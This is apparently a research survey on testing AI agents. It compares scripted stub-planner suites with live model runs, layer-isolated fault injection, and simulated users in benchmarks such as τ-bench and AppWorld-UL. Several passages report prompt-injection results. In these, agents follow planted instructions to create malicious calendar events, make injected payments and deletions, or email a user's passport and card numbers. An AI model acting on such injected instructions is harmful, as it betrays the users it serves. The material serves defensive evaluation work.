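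|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full runtime | 33 of 33 | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Direct tool wrapper | 30 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Confirmation wrapper | 31 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Tool-category filter | 24 of 33 | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| No approval check | 32 of 33 | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
| No separation of memory between processes | 33 of 33 | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
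| No reduction of a child process's permissions | 33 of 33 | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

In the "0 of 119" result, the 119 are effects that definitely took place, and all of them were allowed. The total excludes attempts that the runtime blocked, so the result doesn't mean that 119 attacks were stopped. If the harness can't establish whether an effect happened, it treats the result as invalid, not safe.

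The wrappers' unauthorised rates are also hard to compare because they have different denominators. The confirmation wrapper's rate is 31% and the direct wrapper's is 69%, but both let through 20 unauthorised effects. Zhang built the wrappers by leaving out parts of the runtime, and the harness models some effects that the wrappers don't support. Zhang calls the "category filter" a sandbox in the results, but it is not a container or virtual machine. As Zhang acknowledges, the comparison shows the effect of those omissions in this suite and provides little evidence about the security of wrapper products in general.

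The last three rows are more informative because only one safeguard is removed in each. Removing the separation of memory let through two unauthorised effects, and removing the limit on child processes let through one. Removing the approval check let through none, although one task failed. Another check may have caught the forbidden actions, or the suite may have had no plan that only the approval check would have blocked.

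Zhang reports the live results separately. One model configuration attempted four kinds of work, three times each: maintaining a code repository, using a customer portal in a browser, reconciling conflicting sources and analysing data. In the browser task, the agent had to ignore an instruction planted in the customer's text, account for a new constraint after a restart, issue exactly one partial refund and read the order back. All 12 runs were safe and completed their tasks. They used 189 model calls and about 3.9 million input tokens.

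Twelve runs is a small sample. An agent that fails one run in five would have about a 7% chance of passing all twelve. The safety score also counts a forbidden call as a success if the runtime blocks it, so a score of 12 out of 12 doesn't rule out that the model attempted forbidden calls.

A second live experiment produced results that scripts could not have, because a script's author decides in advance whether a run exits and how many model calls it makes. Zhang gave the model 15 pairs of runs with the same goals, once with a short list of tools that it could expand and once with the full list. All 30 runs reached the required end state, but only 26 counted as fully correct, because three didn't exit properly and one took the wrong route. The short list reduced the average prompt tokens per run from about 104,000 to 71,000 but raised the average number of model calls from 3.7 to 6.6.

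Zhang writes that the offline suite "isolates Runtime mediation rather than model judgment". Its 33 passes are evidence about the code that handles requests, so they don't add to the 12 live successes.

### Mock results are not model results

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compares safety-trained models with modified versions that refuse less, on 30 tasks such as finding a planted vulnerability in local code. The harness includes a stub planner in the form of a deterministic mock backend. David and Gervais use it only to validate the artifact, meaning the software and data released with the paper, and do not count its runs as evidence about models. The mock runs check that the harness coordinates a run correctly, that its records have the right format, that the analysis code works and that the redaction step removes sensitive details.

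This study compared the official Gemma 4 31B, which succeeded in 0.7% of runs, with a less restricted derivative, which succeeded in 14.0%. A mock has no safety training to remove, so mixing its results with the models' results would have made no sense.

Live pilot runs also exposed a problem that well-formed mock output would miss. The first version of the harness accepted only tool calls in the exact format it had declared, and several of the safety-trained conditions failed mostly for that reason. For all the full runs, David and Gervais added a controller that repairs two common formatting mistakes and redirects an agent that keeps asking for the same list of files. They could now script these mistakes to test the repair code repeatedly.

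*WOLF* (2025) tests deception by having language models play the party game Werewolf. A language model normally scores how suspicious each statement is, but in control runs fixed rules assign the scores, so the developers can check that the harness correctly updates each player's running suspicion score. They keep these runs separate from the ones with live players.

### The objection that scripted suites pass by construction

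The developer of the refund agent wrote the confirmation check, the plan that breaks the rule and the expected rejection, so it is fair to ask what a pass proves. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026) ran 616 cases through a rule checker for financial agents, using rules and expected answers that the same people had written together. The paper calls the result conformance to a specification and describes one row of zeros as "zero by construction". *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) likewise treats its frozen test suites as measuring agreement with stated rules, not the ability to detect unseen faults.

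But conformance isn't guaranteed, because code often fails to do what its author intended. One way to check that a test suite can catch such failures is to break the code on purpose. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) has 43 fixed test cases for a runtime that governs tool calls, and all of them pass on the intact code. Disabling five mechanisms one at a time made between 2 and 15 cases fail. The suite can therefore detect these faults, although for at least one mechanism only two cases did.

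A runtime with a missing check can still pass its tests if another check blocks the same attack. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes 16 versions of a runtime, each with a check removed and each tested on a full set of attacks and a full set of legitimate tasks. Sometimes a later check stopped the attack, so the researchers added cases that isolate individual checks, such as a request from the right owner with an expired permission. Overlapping checks may also explain why Agent libOS produced no unauthorised effects without its approval check.

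In all these tests, the people who wrote the suite also chose what to break. Xu and Tao (2026) removed that advantage in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*. They tested a suite of eleven checks for the code that rebuilds an agent's chat window from incoming events. The suite passed a correct version and failed a version full of defects. Most suites get no more validation than that. But when they removed only the code that ignores repeated events, all eleven checks still passed, because a second safeguard happened to reject the repeats in the test inputs.

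Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, froze the suite and asked a reader who hadn't seen the test inputs to specify ten faults. The suite caught five. Three of the others made no difference on any input in the suite, so no oracle could have found them. The remaining two corrupted the program's internal state without changing anything visible. Xu and Tao then added five inputs, kept the old oracles' conditions and caught all five missed faults. The repair worked, but it doesn't count as catching ten out of ten new faults. The original five out of ten isn't a general detection rate either, because the reader was trying to get past the suite.

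The two refund scripts miss the same bugs. Suppose the confirmation check compares the order number but not the amount. `confirm_first` passes because the amounts match, and `skip_quote` passes because there is no quote. Only a plan that quotes $40 and refunds $45 would expose the bug. Or suppose the scaffold doesn't invalidate a confirmation after it is used. The database and the trace are both correct after `confirm_first`, so the bug shows up only when a plan calls `issue_refund` twice. Adding more plans like the first two wouldn't help. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites a report by Bilal and Mughal on a rental-search assistant whose 1,553 tests kept passing while users kept finding defects.

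The better reply to the objection is that enforcement code works the same way whichever model is attached. If the scaffold rejects every unconfirmed refund, a shop can change its model without losing that protection. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. It tested the same checks with a Gemma model and a Llama model on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. On the Slack tasks, attacks succeeded 70.5% of the time against the undefended Gemma agent and 59.0% against Llama. With the checks on, none of the Slack runs that AgentDojo flagged as successful attacks had executed a malicious call. Across all four groups of tasks, only three flagged runs had executed one, all in the travel tasks, one with Gemma and two with Llama. However, the flag missed some injected payments to known payees in the banking tasks, and attacker-ordered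 deletions in nine of Llama's workspace runs.

In the travel tasks, both models created the same malicious calendar event because one check was weaker than the policy it implemented. Llama also emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy didn't forbid this. Both models ran against the same code, but Llama's request exposed a second gap in the rules. A scripted suite would have found that gap only if someone had thought to include the request.

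Live runs can leave enforcement code mostly untested. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), researchers planted a corrupted value in 110 tasks, but the live planner used it in a tool call in only 17, so the code meant to block such calls had nothing to block in the other 93. A stub could have made the bad call in all 110. It would have saved almost no money, since all 160 planner calls in the experiment cost about one US cent in total. But the live runs also showed that 16 of the 17 bad calls came from a single form of attack, in which one document gave the instruction and another gave the value.

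Other attacks trick the agent far more often. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a browser agent sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs with a defence installed, and the defence rejected it every time. The paper reports the number of runs with a rejection because zero completed attacks could also mean that the agent never sent the request. A stub test needs this count too, because a bug in the harness could stop the unsafe call from reaching the check.

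Evaluations can also combine scripted and live tests. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) used live models to find out which requests they would make, then held each request fixed while changing the permission rules. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) starts its live benchmark only after the enforcement code has passed its conformance tests, since good benchmark results can't make up for code that violates its specification.

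A stub planner can't test a rule that exists only in the prompt. If the shop removed the confirmation check and instead instructed the model to ask first, `skip_quote` would issue the refund every time, whatever the instruction said. The shop would need live runs to find out how often the model follows it.

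## Testing the fixed code around the model, layer by layer

A test with a stub planner runs the agent's whole loop, so when it fails, the developer still has to work out which part of the scaffold caused the failure. A developer can also skip the loop and call each part directly with a known input, then check the result against the expected output. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes doing this for a working agent that takes food and drink orders for restaurant brands. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places an order once the customer confirms it.

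### Layers and slices

Zhang and colleagues divided the agent into layers, each with one job. Early layers match the customer's words to catalogue items and classify the message by type. Later ones choose tools, split a request into sub-goals and decide when to escalate. Other layers recalculate prices, check for allergens and reject off-topic requests.

Each layer has a slice, a group of test cases for that layer alone. A case for the price check supplies a cart and the brand's price list, then calls the function that recalculates the bill. It passes only if the result matches the expected total to the cent and the function rejects the right items. No case calls a model, so the same code always gets the same result. This works only for layers whose output follows from fixed rules, so the tone of a reply still needs a live test.

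The suite has 238 cases in 23 slices. Of these cases, 225 test single layers and run in 2.39 seconds, including start-up. The other 13 are older end-to-end cases that run separately. Live conversations with the same agent take a median of 73 seconds each, about 30 times as long as all 225 layer tests, and the slowest 5% take more than 192 seconds. Layer tests and live conversations measure different things, but the layer tests are fast enough for the team to run on every proposed code change.

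A stored file, the locked baseline, records how many cases each slice has and how many passed. All 238 cases passed when the team froze the file. If a code change lowers any slice's pass rate below the baseline, the harness blocks the change. *CASPER* (2026) cites a similar argument, that software built on language models should be tracked by slice because one overall score is too coarse and single cases are too fine. However, its slices group related inputs rather than tests of one piece of code.

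### Breaking one layer at a time

Zhang and colleagues broke seven layers, one at a time, to test whether the slices could locate a fault. Each time, they replaced one function in memory with a degraded version, checked that the replacement had taken effect and reran the whole suite. They didn't alter the safety validator, pricing or prompts, so the experiment doesn't cover the price and allergen checks.

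The counts of failed cases below follow from the published rates and slice sizes:

| Fault | Failed in matching slice | Fall in slice's pass rate | Failed in whole suite | Fall in overall pass rate | Slices affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalates | 8 of 16 | 50.0 points | 11 | 4.6 points | 2 |
| Detects no intent signals | 5 of 20 | 25.0 | 10 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Security scan allows everything | 12 of 19 | 63.2 | 12 | 5.0 | 1 |
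| Never rejects off-topic requests | 4 of 11 | 36.4 | 4 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Never rewrites the customer's wording | 12 of 15 | 80.0 | 14 | 5.9 | 3 |
| Never splits a request into sub-goals | 10 of 11 | 90.9 | 14 | 5.9 | 2 |
| Matches nothing to the catalogue | 20 of 21 | 95.2 | 63 | 26.5 | 9 |

The first six faults were local. They lowered the overall pass rate by 1.7 to 5.9 points and the pass rate on the matching slice by 25 to 91 points. The catalogue fault spread much further because many later layers use the catalogue match.

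Zhang and colleagues concede that a slice failing when its own layer breaks is nearly tautological, since they wrote the slice to test that layer. The experiment is more informative about whether the other slices are unaffected. For each fault, they ranked the 19 slices that have cases by how far their results fell, and the matching slice came first for five faults and second for two.

The ranking depends partly on slice size. With no intent signals, five of the 20 intent cases and five of the six product knowledge cases failed. The knowledge slice ranked first, with a fall of 83 points, because it has fewer cases. Half the failures were outside the intent slice, although the fault was supposed to be local to it.

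### Why the overall pass rate hides a fault

Zhang and colleagues use "masking" for a large fall in one slice that barely shows in the overall pass rate. This follows from the slice's share of the suite. If slice s has nₛ of the N cases and its pass rate falls by dₛ, the overall pass rate falls by

D = Σ (nₛ / N) dₛ

The security slice has 19 of the 238 cases (8.0%). When its pass rate fell by 63.2 points and no other slice moved, the overall rate fell by 0.080 × 63.2, or 5.0 points. Even if all 19 cases had failed, the overall rate would have fallen by at most 8 points. Giving all 19 slices equal weight wouldn't help, because the same fall would lower their average by just 3.3 points.

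The size of the fall therefore depends on how many cases the suite has for each layer, and doesn't measure how many customers a fault would affect. A security scan that allows everything lowers the score on this suite by 5 points, but it wouldn't necessarily spoil 5% of orders.

Masking also matters less in this suite than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They argue that someone could mistake a fall of a few points for run-to-run variation, which a suite without a model doesn't have. A fall of 1.7 points means four cases failed, and any test runner can list them. Every slice with cases starts at 100%, so blocking a change when any slice falls is the same as blocking it when any case fails, and the slices mainly help the developer find the fault.

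Masking does more harm when a team looks only at the total and tolerates small drops. If the team accepted any total above 90%, all six local faults would get through. Masking is also a serious problem in live evaluations, where two runs of an unchanged agent can easily differ by five points.

As a parallel, *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that the same agent's automatic live check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers found 23 defects. But the cause was different. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded assertion. A language model also scored each conversation for quality, but the check did not use those scores. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check still passed them all.

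### A second brand

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second brand, Starbucks in Singapore, which has a different menu and different ways to customise a drink. They wrote 16 new cases across the seven layers and injected the same faults. Each fault lowered the score on its matching slice by 50 to 100 points. Six of the seven faults left the other slices unchanged, but the catalogue fault again spread, this time to the sub-goal slice.

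This replication is only partly a new test, because the team had already checked that each layer's new slice would fall sharply under its matching fault. It newly shows that the other slices mostly hold steady with a different menu. The agent's code was the same, so the result is little evidence about other agents. The suite had only 16 cases, so each failure lowered the overall pass rate by 6.25 points. That is why the rate fell by 6 to 38 points, much more than before, and why masking largely disappeared.

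### Faults that the suite missed

Four of the 23 slices have no cases: tool routing, memory, personalisation and reflective recall. The harness reports an empty slice as uncovered, with no pass rate, because a summary that averages only the existing cases would still show 100%. Another slice has only three cases and one has a single case, so the team marks both as too small to support much of a conclusion.

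One of the empty slices mattered in production. The team had changed the confirmation check to stop the agent from placing orders that customers hadn't confirmed. For a while, the change also blocked orders that customers had explicitly confirmed, in roughly half of conversations. The automatic live score barely changed, and the team found the fault only when people read the transcripts.

The rule that a confirmed order must go through belongs to the tool-routing layer. The report correctly listed that layer as uncovered, but the gate didn't block anything because it skips slices that were already empty. Zhang and colleagues propose adding a case for the rule. That case could have caught this fault if the code was rejecting confirmed orders, but not if the model had stopped calling the order tool, since the test runs without a model.

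The team also restored two real bugs from the agent's history and ran the suite on each. No slice's results changed either time. One bug broke the agent's memory of an option the customer had picked from a list earlier in the conversation. The other made the off-topic filter reject questions about what the agent could do. Zhang and colleagues say the coverage rule worked as designed, since the suite reported nothing about behaviour it didn't test. That is too generous for the second bug, because the off-topic slice had 11 cases and the report would have shown the layer as covered and passing while the bug was there. They accept that they haven't shown that slices can locate faults nobody planned.

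One case per layer is a low bar for coverage. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) applied stricter measures to the scaffold code that depends on the model's output in ten open-source agents. On average, the agents' own tests ran 44% of the lines in this code. When the researchers planted small faults in it, the tests caught 34% of them. Tests can run a line without catching a fault in it. Those for Kimi Code, the best-tested agent, ran 93% of these lines but caught only 71% of the faults.

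Xiong and colleagues also sampled 700 decision points in this code. The tests tried every outcome for 26% of them and no outcome for 50%. Coverage was highest for policy checks, where the tests tried every outcome for half of the decision points, and lowest for the code that coordinates the agent's steps, where they did so for 14%. This is probably because a test can set a policy decision directly, whereas coordination depends on everything that has happened in the run so far.

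A suite can also show effects that aren't real. In an early version of the fault-injection experiment, the harness reused the same running copy of the agent for every pass. An order placed in one pass was still there in the next, so cases that listed the customer's orders failed. The same slices therefore appeared to react to every injected fault, as if all the layers were connected. Zhang and colleagues discovered the mistake when they ran the suite twice with no fault and got different results. They now start a fresh copy for each pass.

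### Changed behaviour and wrong behaviour

A locked baseline detects changes in behavior, whether or not the original behavior was correct. For example, the refund agent's confirmation check treats "yes please" as a no. If a developer writes test cases by recording what the check currently does, one of them will require "yes please" to cancel the quote. The case passes, and the baseline locks it in. When a colleague later fixes the check, the case fails and the harness blocks the fix. The colleague then has to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong.

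Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and describe their suite as a "drift detector", not a "correctness oracle". *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) likewise notes that a test that takes its expected answers from current behaviour can reveal later changes but not existing faults. If someone instead works out the correct bill from the menu by hand, the price case does check correctness, at least for that cart.

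The risk is greater when a language model writes the tests from existing code. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past code changes to three large Python projects and had a model write tests for the faulty versions. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. After several later code changes, 83% to 91% of the tests that protected a fault still did so. These rates may not apply to Zhang and colleagues' suite, because they wrote its cases by hand from real failures. But a developer who asks a model to fill an empty slice should check the expected answers before adding the tests to the suite.

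The gate can also miss a regression if someone deletes the test that would reveal it. The simplified version that was published compares pass rates but not the number of cases, so removing the one failing case from a slice of 19 would bring the slice back to 100%. The baseline already stores the number of cases, so it would be easy to compare that too.

### AgentAssay: testing the whole workflow with the model in it

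*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its harness runs the complete agent with a live model many times and tests statistically whether a new version does worse than the old one. It returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose the agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 or 100 runs, the result is inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval extends below 85%. After 200 runs at the same success rate, the agent passes.

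To calculate how many runs it needs to compare two versions, AgentAssay uses much the same formula as a comparison of two benchmark scores, with p(1 − p) as the variance of a single run. The constants are 1.645 and 1.282, for a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 215 runs of each version, although the developer can reuse the old version's runs.

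AgentAssay reduces the number of runs by checking the evidence after each run and stopping when the evidence is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's comparison, this took 22 runs on average, while a fixed plan took 100. AgentAssay also turns each trace into a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and how much the run cost, and looks for shifts in these as well as in the pass rate. Bhardwaj evaluated the system on five models and three kinds of task, in 7,605 runs that cost $227.

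In the main result, fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes, against 0% for pass rates. But the agents passed every run in this comparison, so the pass rate never fell. The fingerprints picked up differences in behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show whether any of them would have mattered to a user. Tests with deliberately injected regressions were still in preparation. Bhardwaj also reports a 100% cost saving from analysing stored traces, but this can't apply to checking a new version, which has no stored traces. Bhardwaj acknowledges that such a check needs live runs.

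The two approaches suit different faults. If a developer breaks the escalation rules, the layer tests fail within seconds and identify the right slice. AgentAssay might need dozens of live runs to detect the fault, and a lower pass rate wouldn't show which layer caused it. But if a new prompt makes the model worse at choosing drinks, every layer can still work as specified, and only the live runs can reveal the problem.

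Changes to the scaffold can cause this second kind of fault too. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code on 50 tasks, twice each, with the same model throughout. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls but didn't solve significantly more tasks. Every regression the researchers traced had passed all of the project's automated checks. The riskiest changes were to the code that communicates with the model and the code that decides what stays in its context. A layer test can check that the context code trims a conversation to the right length, but only a live run can show whether the model needed the text it removed.

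## Scripted users, from fixed messages to limited knowledge

A harness for a customer-service agent usually includes a simulated user, a component that takes the agent's latest message and returns the customer's next one. In the product formula for a run, it supplies the term U. The main designs, from least to most freedom, are:

| Design | What the author supplies | What picks the next message | What writes the words | Model calls |
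|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | The messages, in order | Position in the list | The author | None |
| Rule-based agenda | A goal and update rules | Rules, with some random draws | Templates | None, if code can interpret the agent's messages |
| Question-answer pairs | What the customer can be asked, with answers | A match with the agent's question | Usually a model | One per question, or none if code does the matching |
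| Agenda run by a model | A goal in words | A model, using four operations | A model | At least two per reply |
| Free LLM-simulated user | A goal and instructions | A model | A model | One per reply |

A simulated user always gives the same reply to the same conversation if it does not call a model and any random draws use a fixed seed. Designs that call a model are only partly deterministic, even when a stub planner plays the agent.

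### Fixed messages at fixed turns

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL; Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) scores language models on how well they call functions. In the multi-turn tasks of its third version, the user is a list of requests. The harness sends one request, waits for the agent to finish its calls, and then sends the next, so every model gets exactly the same messages. The documentation of EvalScope, a tool that runs the benchmark, describes a check of the system's state at the end of every turn. This check lets the developer see at which turn a run went wrong.

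Some of these tasks leave out a parameter or a function that the agent needs. A fixed list of messages can work here if the author knows when the agent should notice the gap, because the next message can supply what is missing. But that message arrives whether or not the agent asked for it.

Suppose the refund agent's customer has bought two kettles, one for $40 on order A17 and one for $55 on order A23. The scaffold lists both orders in the prompt. The customer wants a refund on A17 but opens with "I'd like a refund for my kettle." The script's only other message is "yes", which its author meant as the reply to the refund quote.

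A careful agent asks which order the customer means and gets the reply "yes". The reply doesn't answer the question, and there is no pending quote to confirm. If the agent asks again, the script has no replies left and the run fails. A careless agent picks A17 without asking, quotes $40, gets a "yes" and issues the refund. This passes both parts of the oracle. If it picks A23 instead, it fails. An agent that guesses at random therefore passes half the time, while asking always leads to failure.

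The author could insert "Order A17, please" before the "yes", and the careful agent would then pass. But if the agent also asked why the customer was returning the kettle, the replies would again not match its questions. Fixed messages work best with a stub planner, because the same person writes both sides of the conversation and can make them match.

### Agendas

Researchers working on spoken dialogue systems dealt with this problem long before agents ran on language models. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated user built to train a tourist information service when no recorded conversations were available. The simulated user has a goal and an agenda. The goal has constraints, such as a central bar that serves beer, and requests, such as the bar's phone number. The agenda is a stack of the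 things the user still has to say, with the most urgent on top. At the start, the program turns every constraint into an `inform` item and every request into a `request` item, and puts `bye` at the bottom.

After each message from the system, the program pushes new items onto the stack and removes any that are no longer needed. It then takes the top n items as the user's next turn:

a = A[N − n + 1 … N]

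Here, A is the agenda, N is the number of items on it and A[N] is the top item. In the paper's example, the system offers a wine bar and asks about the price range. The program pushes an answer about the price onto the agenda, then a correction about the drink on top of it. It takes only the top item, so the user insists on beer and mentions the price one turn later.

The simulator randomly chooses n, which represents how much the user volunteers at once, and picks between possible reactions, such as a plain "no" or a full correction. Schatzmann and colleagues set these probabilities by hand. A developer who fixes the random seed gets the same choices every time.

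An agenda can handle the case of the two kettles. The goal would include order A17 and the amount of $40. If the agent asks which order the customer means, a rule pushes `inform(order=A17)`. If the agent quotes $55, which conflicts with the goal, a rule pushes `negate`. The fixed script would have accepted the wrong quote.

Interpreting the agent's messages is difficult. The 2007 simulator exchanges labelled acts with the dialogue system, such as a request for the price range, so it never reads or writes sentences. A modern agent writes free text, so the simulated user needs a way to recognise "Was it the cheaper one?" as a question about the order. Keyword rules will miss some phrasings, and a language model would make the user less repeatable. Code can recognise the refund agent's quotes exactly because their wording is fixed, but its other messages still have to be interpreted.

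Schatzmann and colleagues then tested the trained system with 40 people. It recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations, even though it misrecognized about 30% of the words. So their simulated user was good enough to train a working system, but this doesn't establish that it can be used to determine which of two systems is better.

### Users with a fixed set of answers

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, restrict what the user can reveal and let the agent decide when to ask. They built on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps such as Gmail and Amazon. They define a task as

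T = (I, S₀, E, K)

where I is the instruction to the agent, S₀ is the initial state of the apps, E is the evaluation function and K is the user's knowledge, a set of question-answer pairs {(q₁, a₁), …, (qₙ, aₙ)}. If K is empty, the agent already has everything it needs.

To create a task, Chen and colleagues start from one with an empty K and make a gap in it. For example, they change "return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15" to "return the shirt I bought last week", add other recent shirt purchases, and move the fact that the user means the Nike shirt into K. Some other tasks contain a request that the agent can't carry out as stated, so it has to report the problem and get a new goal. Others contain an action that needs the user's approval. Of the 516 tasks, 306 have one kind of gap and 210 combine two or three.

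The agent reaches the user through a tool, so the user speaks only in reply and can't end the conversation. A language model plays the user. It first states which question-answer pair in K matches the agent's question, then gives the answer from that pair in its own words. If no pair matches, it deflects with a reply like "Please decide it yourself".

For the refund task, the same design might look like this:

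```
K = {
    "which order":          "Order A17, the $40 one.",
    "refund $40 on A17?":   "yes",
}

def reply(question):
    q = match(question, K)        # keyword rules or a language model
    if q is None:
        off_script.append(question)
        return "I'm not sure what to say to that."
    asked.add(q)
    return K[q]
```

The careful agent now gets a useful answer, whether it asks before or after looking up the orders. If it quotes $55 on A23, nothing in K matches, so the customer doesn't say yes and the scaffold cancels the quote.

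The wording of the default reply can affect what the agent does. If the agent asks, "Shall I refund the other kettle as well?", a live model could easily take "Please decide it yourself" as permission. A vague reply is safer here, although a real customer would have said no.

A developer can avoid the model altogether by having the agent choose a topic for its question, such as `order` or `reason`, from a menu, so that matching becomes a table lookup. But this changes the agent's tools, and the menu gives the agent hints about which questions are worth asking.

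### Checking that the agent asked

Because K is written down, the harness can check whether the agent asked for everything it needed. Chen and colleagues count a task as complete only if the final state is right and the agent has asked every required question in K. In the kettle task, `asked` must contain "which order", so an agent that guessed A17 correctly would now fail.

The check doesn't penalise extra questions. Chen and colleagues reason that many tasks have several valid solutions and nobody could list every reasonable question in advance. But the check depends on the user's model to report which pair each question matched, and a mistake there can corrupt both the reply and the grade. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 replies by hand and found four wrong (1.3%).

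Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the six models tested. When it acted by writing code, it completed 48.6% of all tasks and 35.7% of those that combined gaps. When it called functions one at a time, it completed 27.3% of all tasks. Each task with an ambiguous instruction had one necessary question, which the model asked 61.8% of the time. Newer models may well ask more often.

GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks in the normal set-up. It completed 78.1% when Chen and colleagues put all of K in its prompt, so that it didn't need to ask anything, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer. The last two figures count only the final state, since there was no questioning to grade. Even with no answers, it completed 24.5% of the ambiguous tasks, presumably because it sometimes guessed right. That is a good reason to check the questions as well as the database.

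GPT-5.5 scored 39.2% when GPT-4.1 replaced the model that played the user, and 44.5% when GPT-5 did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the simulated user is stable. If these are single runs, chance alone could produce a range of about 5 points, so the scores neither prove that the user's model matters nor rule out a difference of a few points.

The benchmark also includes a simulated user that runs without a model. To confirm that each task is solvable, Chen and colleagues run a reference solution and replace the user's replies with the stored answers from K. The solution contains exactly the expected questions, so they don't need to be interpreted. This is equivalent to testing the refund agent with a stub planner and a fixed script.

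### An agenda with a model writing the words

A language model can also take over the parts of an agenda that are hard to write as rules. In ARGUS, the system that Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARGUS*, a model first converts a written description of the customer into a profile and a list of tasks, which go on a stack. Every turn then takes two steps. In the first, a model chooses one or more operations on the stack, and ordinary code carries them out:

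- `PUSH` puts a new item on top when something has to be dealt with before the current task, such as a question from the agent.
- `POP` removes the top item once the user has dealt with it.
- `MODIFY` changes a pending item when the agent's message triggers a condition in the user's instructions.
- `WAIT` leaves the stack as it is. The user still replies.

In the second step, a model reads the updated stack and writes the reply. For example, one customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a full-size, clicky one with a backlight, but will do without the backlight if the shop has none. When the agent reports that nothing matches, `MODIFY` drops the backlight from the request. In the example of the two kettles, the agent's question about the order would lead to a `PUSH`, then a `POP` after the customer has answered.

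Only the code that updates the stack is deterministic. The model can still choose the wrong operation, and the code ignores invalid operations without reporting them to the model, so the stack can fall behind the conversation.

Zheng and colleagues compared ARGUS with the plain simulator from *τ²-Bench*, in which a model gets the whole goal as text and writes each reply in one step. They scored the user's behaviour as well as the agent's task success. For behaviour, another model judges each conversation on 12 criteria in four groups: faithfulness to the facts, obedience to the user's instructions, progress towards the goal, and format. A conversation passes a group only if it meets every criterion in it. The behaviour score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates:

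CBS = 4 / (1/S_faith + 1/S_policy + 1/S_goal + 1/S_format)

The harmonic mean penalises a serious weakness in any one group. A simulator with pass rates of 0.95 in three groups and 0.35 in the fourth scores 0.665, while one with 0.80 in all four scores 0.80.

These are the averages over the six models that played the user, in per cent:

| Domain | Behaviour, plain | Behaviour, ARGUS | Task success, plain | Task success, ARGUS |
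|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 67 | 84 | 46 | 58 |
| Airline | 68 | 79 | 42 | 40 |
| Telecom | 57 | 70 | 24 | 33 |
| MultiWOZ (travel and local services) | 83 | 83 | 55 | 61 |

In the airline tasks, ARGUS behaved better with all six models, but the agent's success rate rose with only two of them, by 2.0 and 0.4 points. With the other four, it fell by 1.2 to 5.2 points.

Better behaviour by the user doesn't necessarily raise the agent's success rate, because a user who reveals details too early or accepts whatever the agent offers makes the task easier. The user had broken at least one rule in 34% of the agent's successful conversations with ARGUS, compared with 48% to 61% with the plain simulator and four other alternatives. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat task success as a secondary measure. That is a fair reason not to count the airline result against ARGUS, but it also means the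 12-point rise in retail isn't good evidence in its favour.

One weakness of the behaviour score is that the same model, Qwen3 235B, was the judge, the agent and one of the six simulated users, although a different judge, from DeepSeek, agreed on 92% of the comparisons between methods in retail. The stack also accounts for only part of the improvement. When Zheng and colleagues gave the plain simulator the same structured goals and similar rules of behaviour, its retail score with Qwen3 30B rose from 65.1 to 78.0, compared with 85.6 for ARGUS. Clearer instructions therefore account for more than half of the improvement with that model, and a little under half with Gemma 3 27B.

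### Free users

In τ-bench, the language model that plays the customer gets a hidden instruction describing the customer and what they want, and samples its replies at a temperature of 1. When it judges the request settled, it outputs a stop marker, and the harness grades the final database. To allow this, Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that each task should have only one correct outcome, however the conversation goes.

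A free user can answer "Was it the cheaper one?" and questions nobody foresaw, such as whether the kettle is still in its box. But it can also make mistakes that count against the agent. In one case that Yao and colleagues describe, the customer approved a lamp that the agent had recommended without checking its features. In another, the customer agreed to exchange one item without knowing that the shop allowed only one exchange, so the remaining items could not be exchanged. They point out that real customers don't know shop policies either. They traced four of the 40 failed runs they examined to the user's instructions.

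Later measurements found more errors. *τ²-Bench* reports a 40% error rate for the simulated user in τ-bench's retail tasks, including 12% with critical errors. If each critical error caused a failure, a perfect agent would score about 88%. In the newer telecom tasks, where the user can report only what the simulated phone shows, the error rate was 16%, including 6% with critical errors. Limiting what the user can do and see made it more reliable, even though its words were not scripted.

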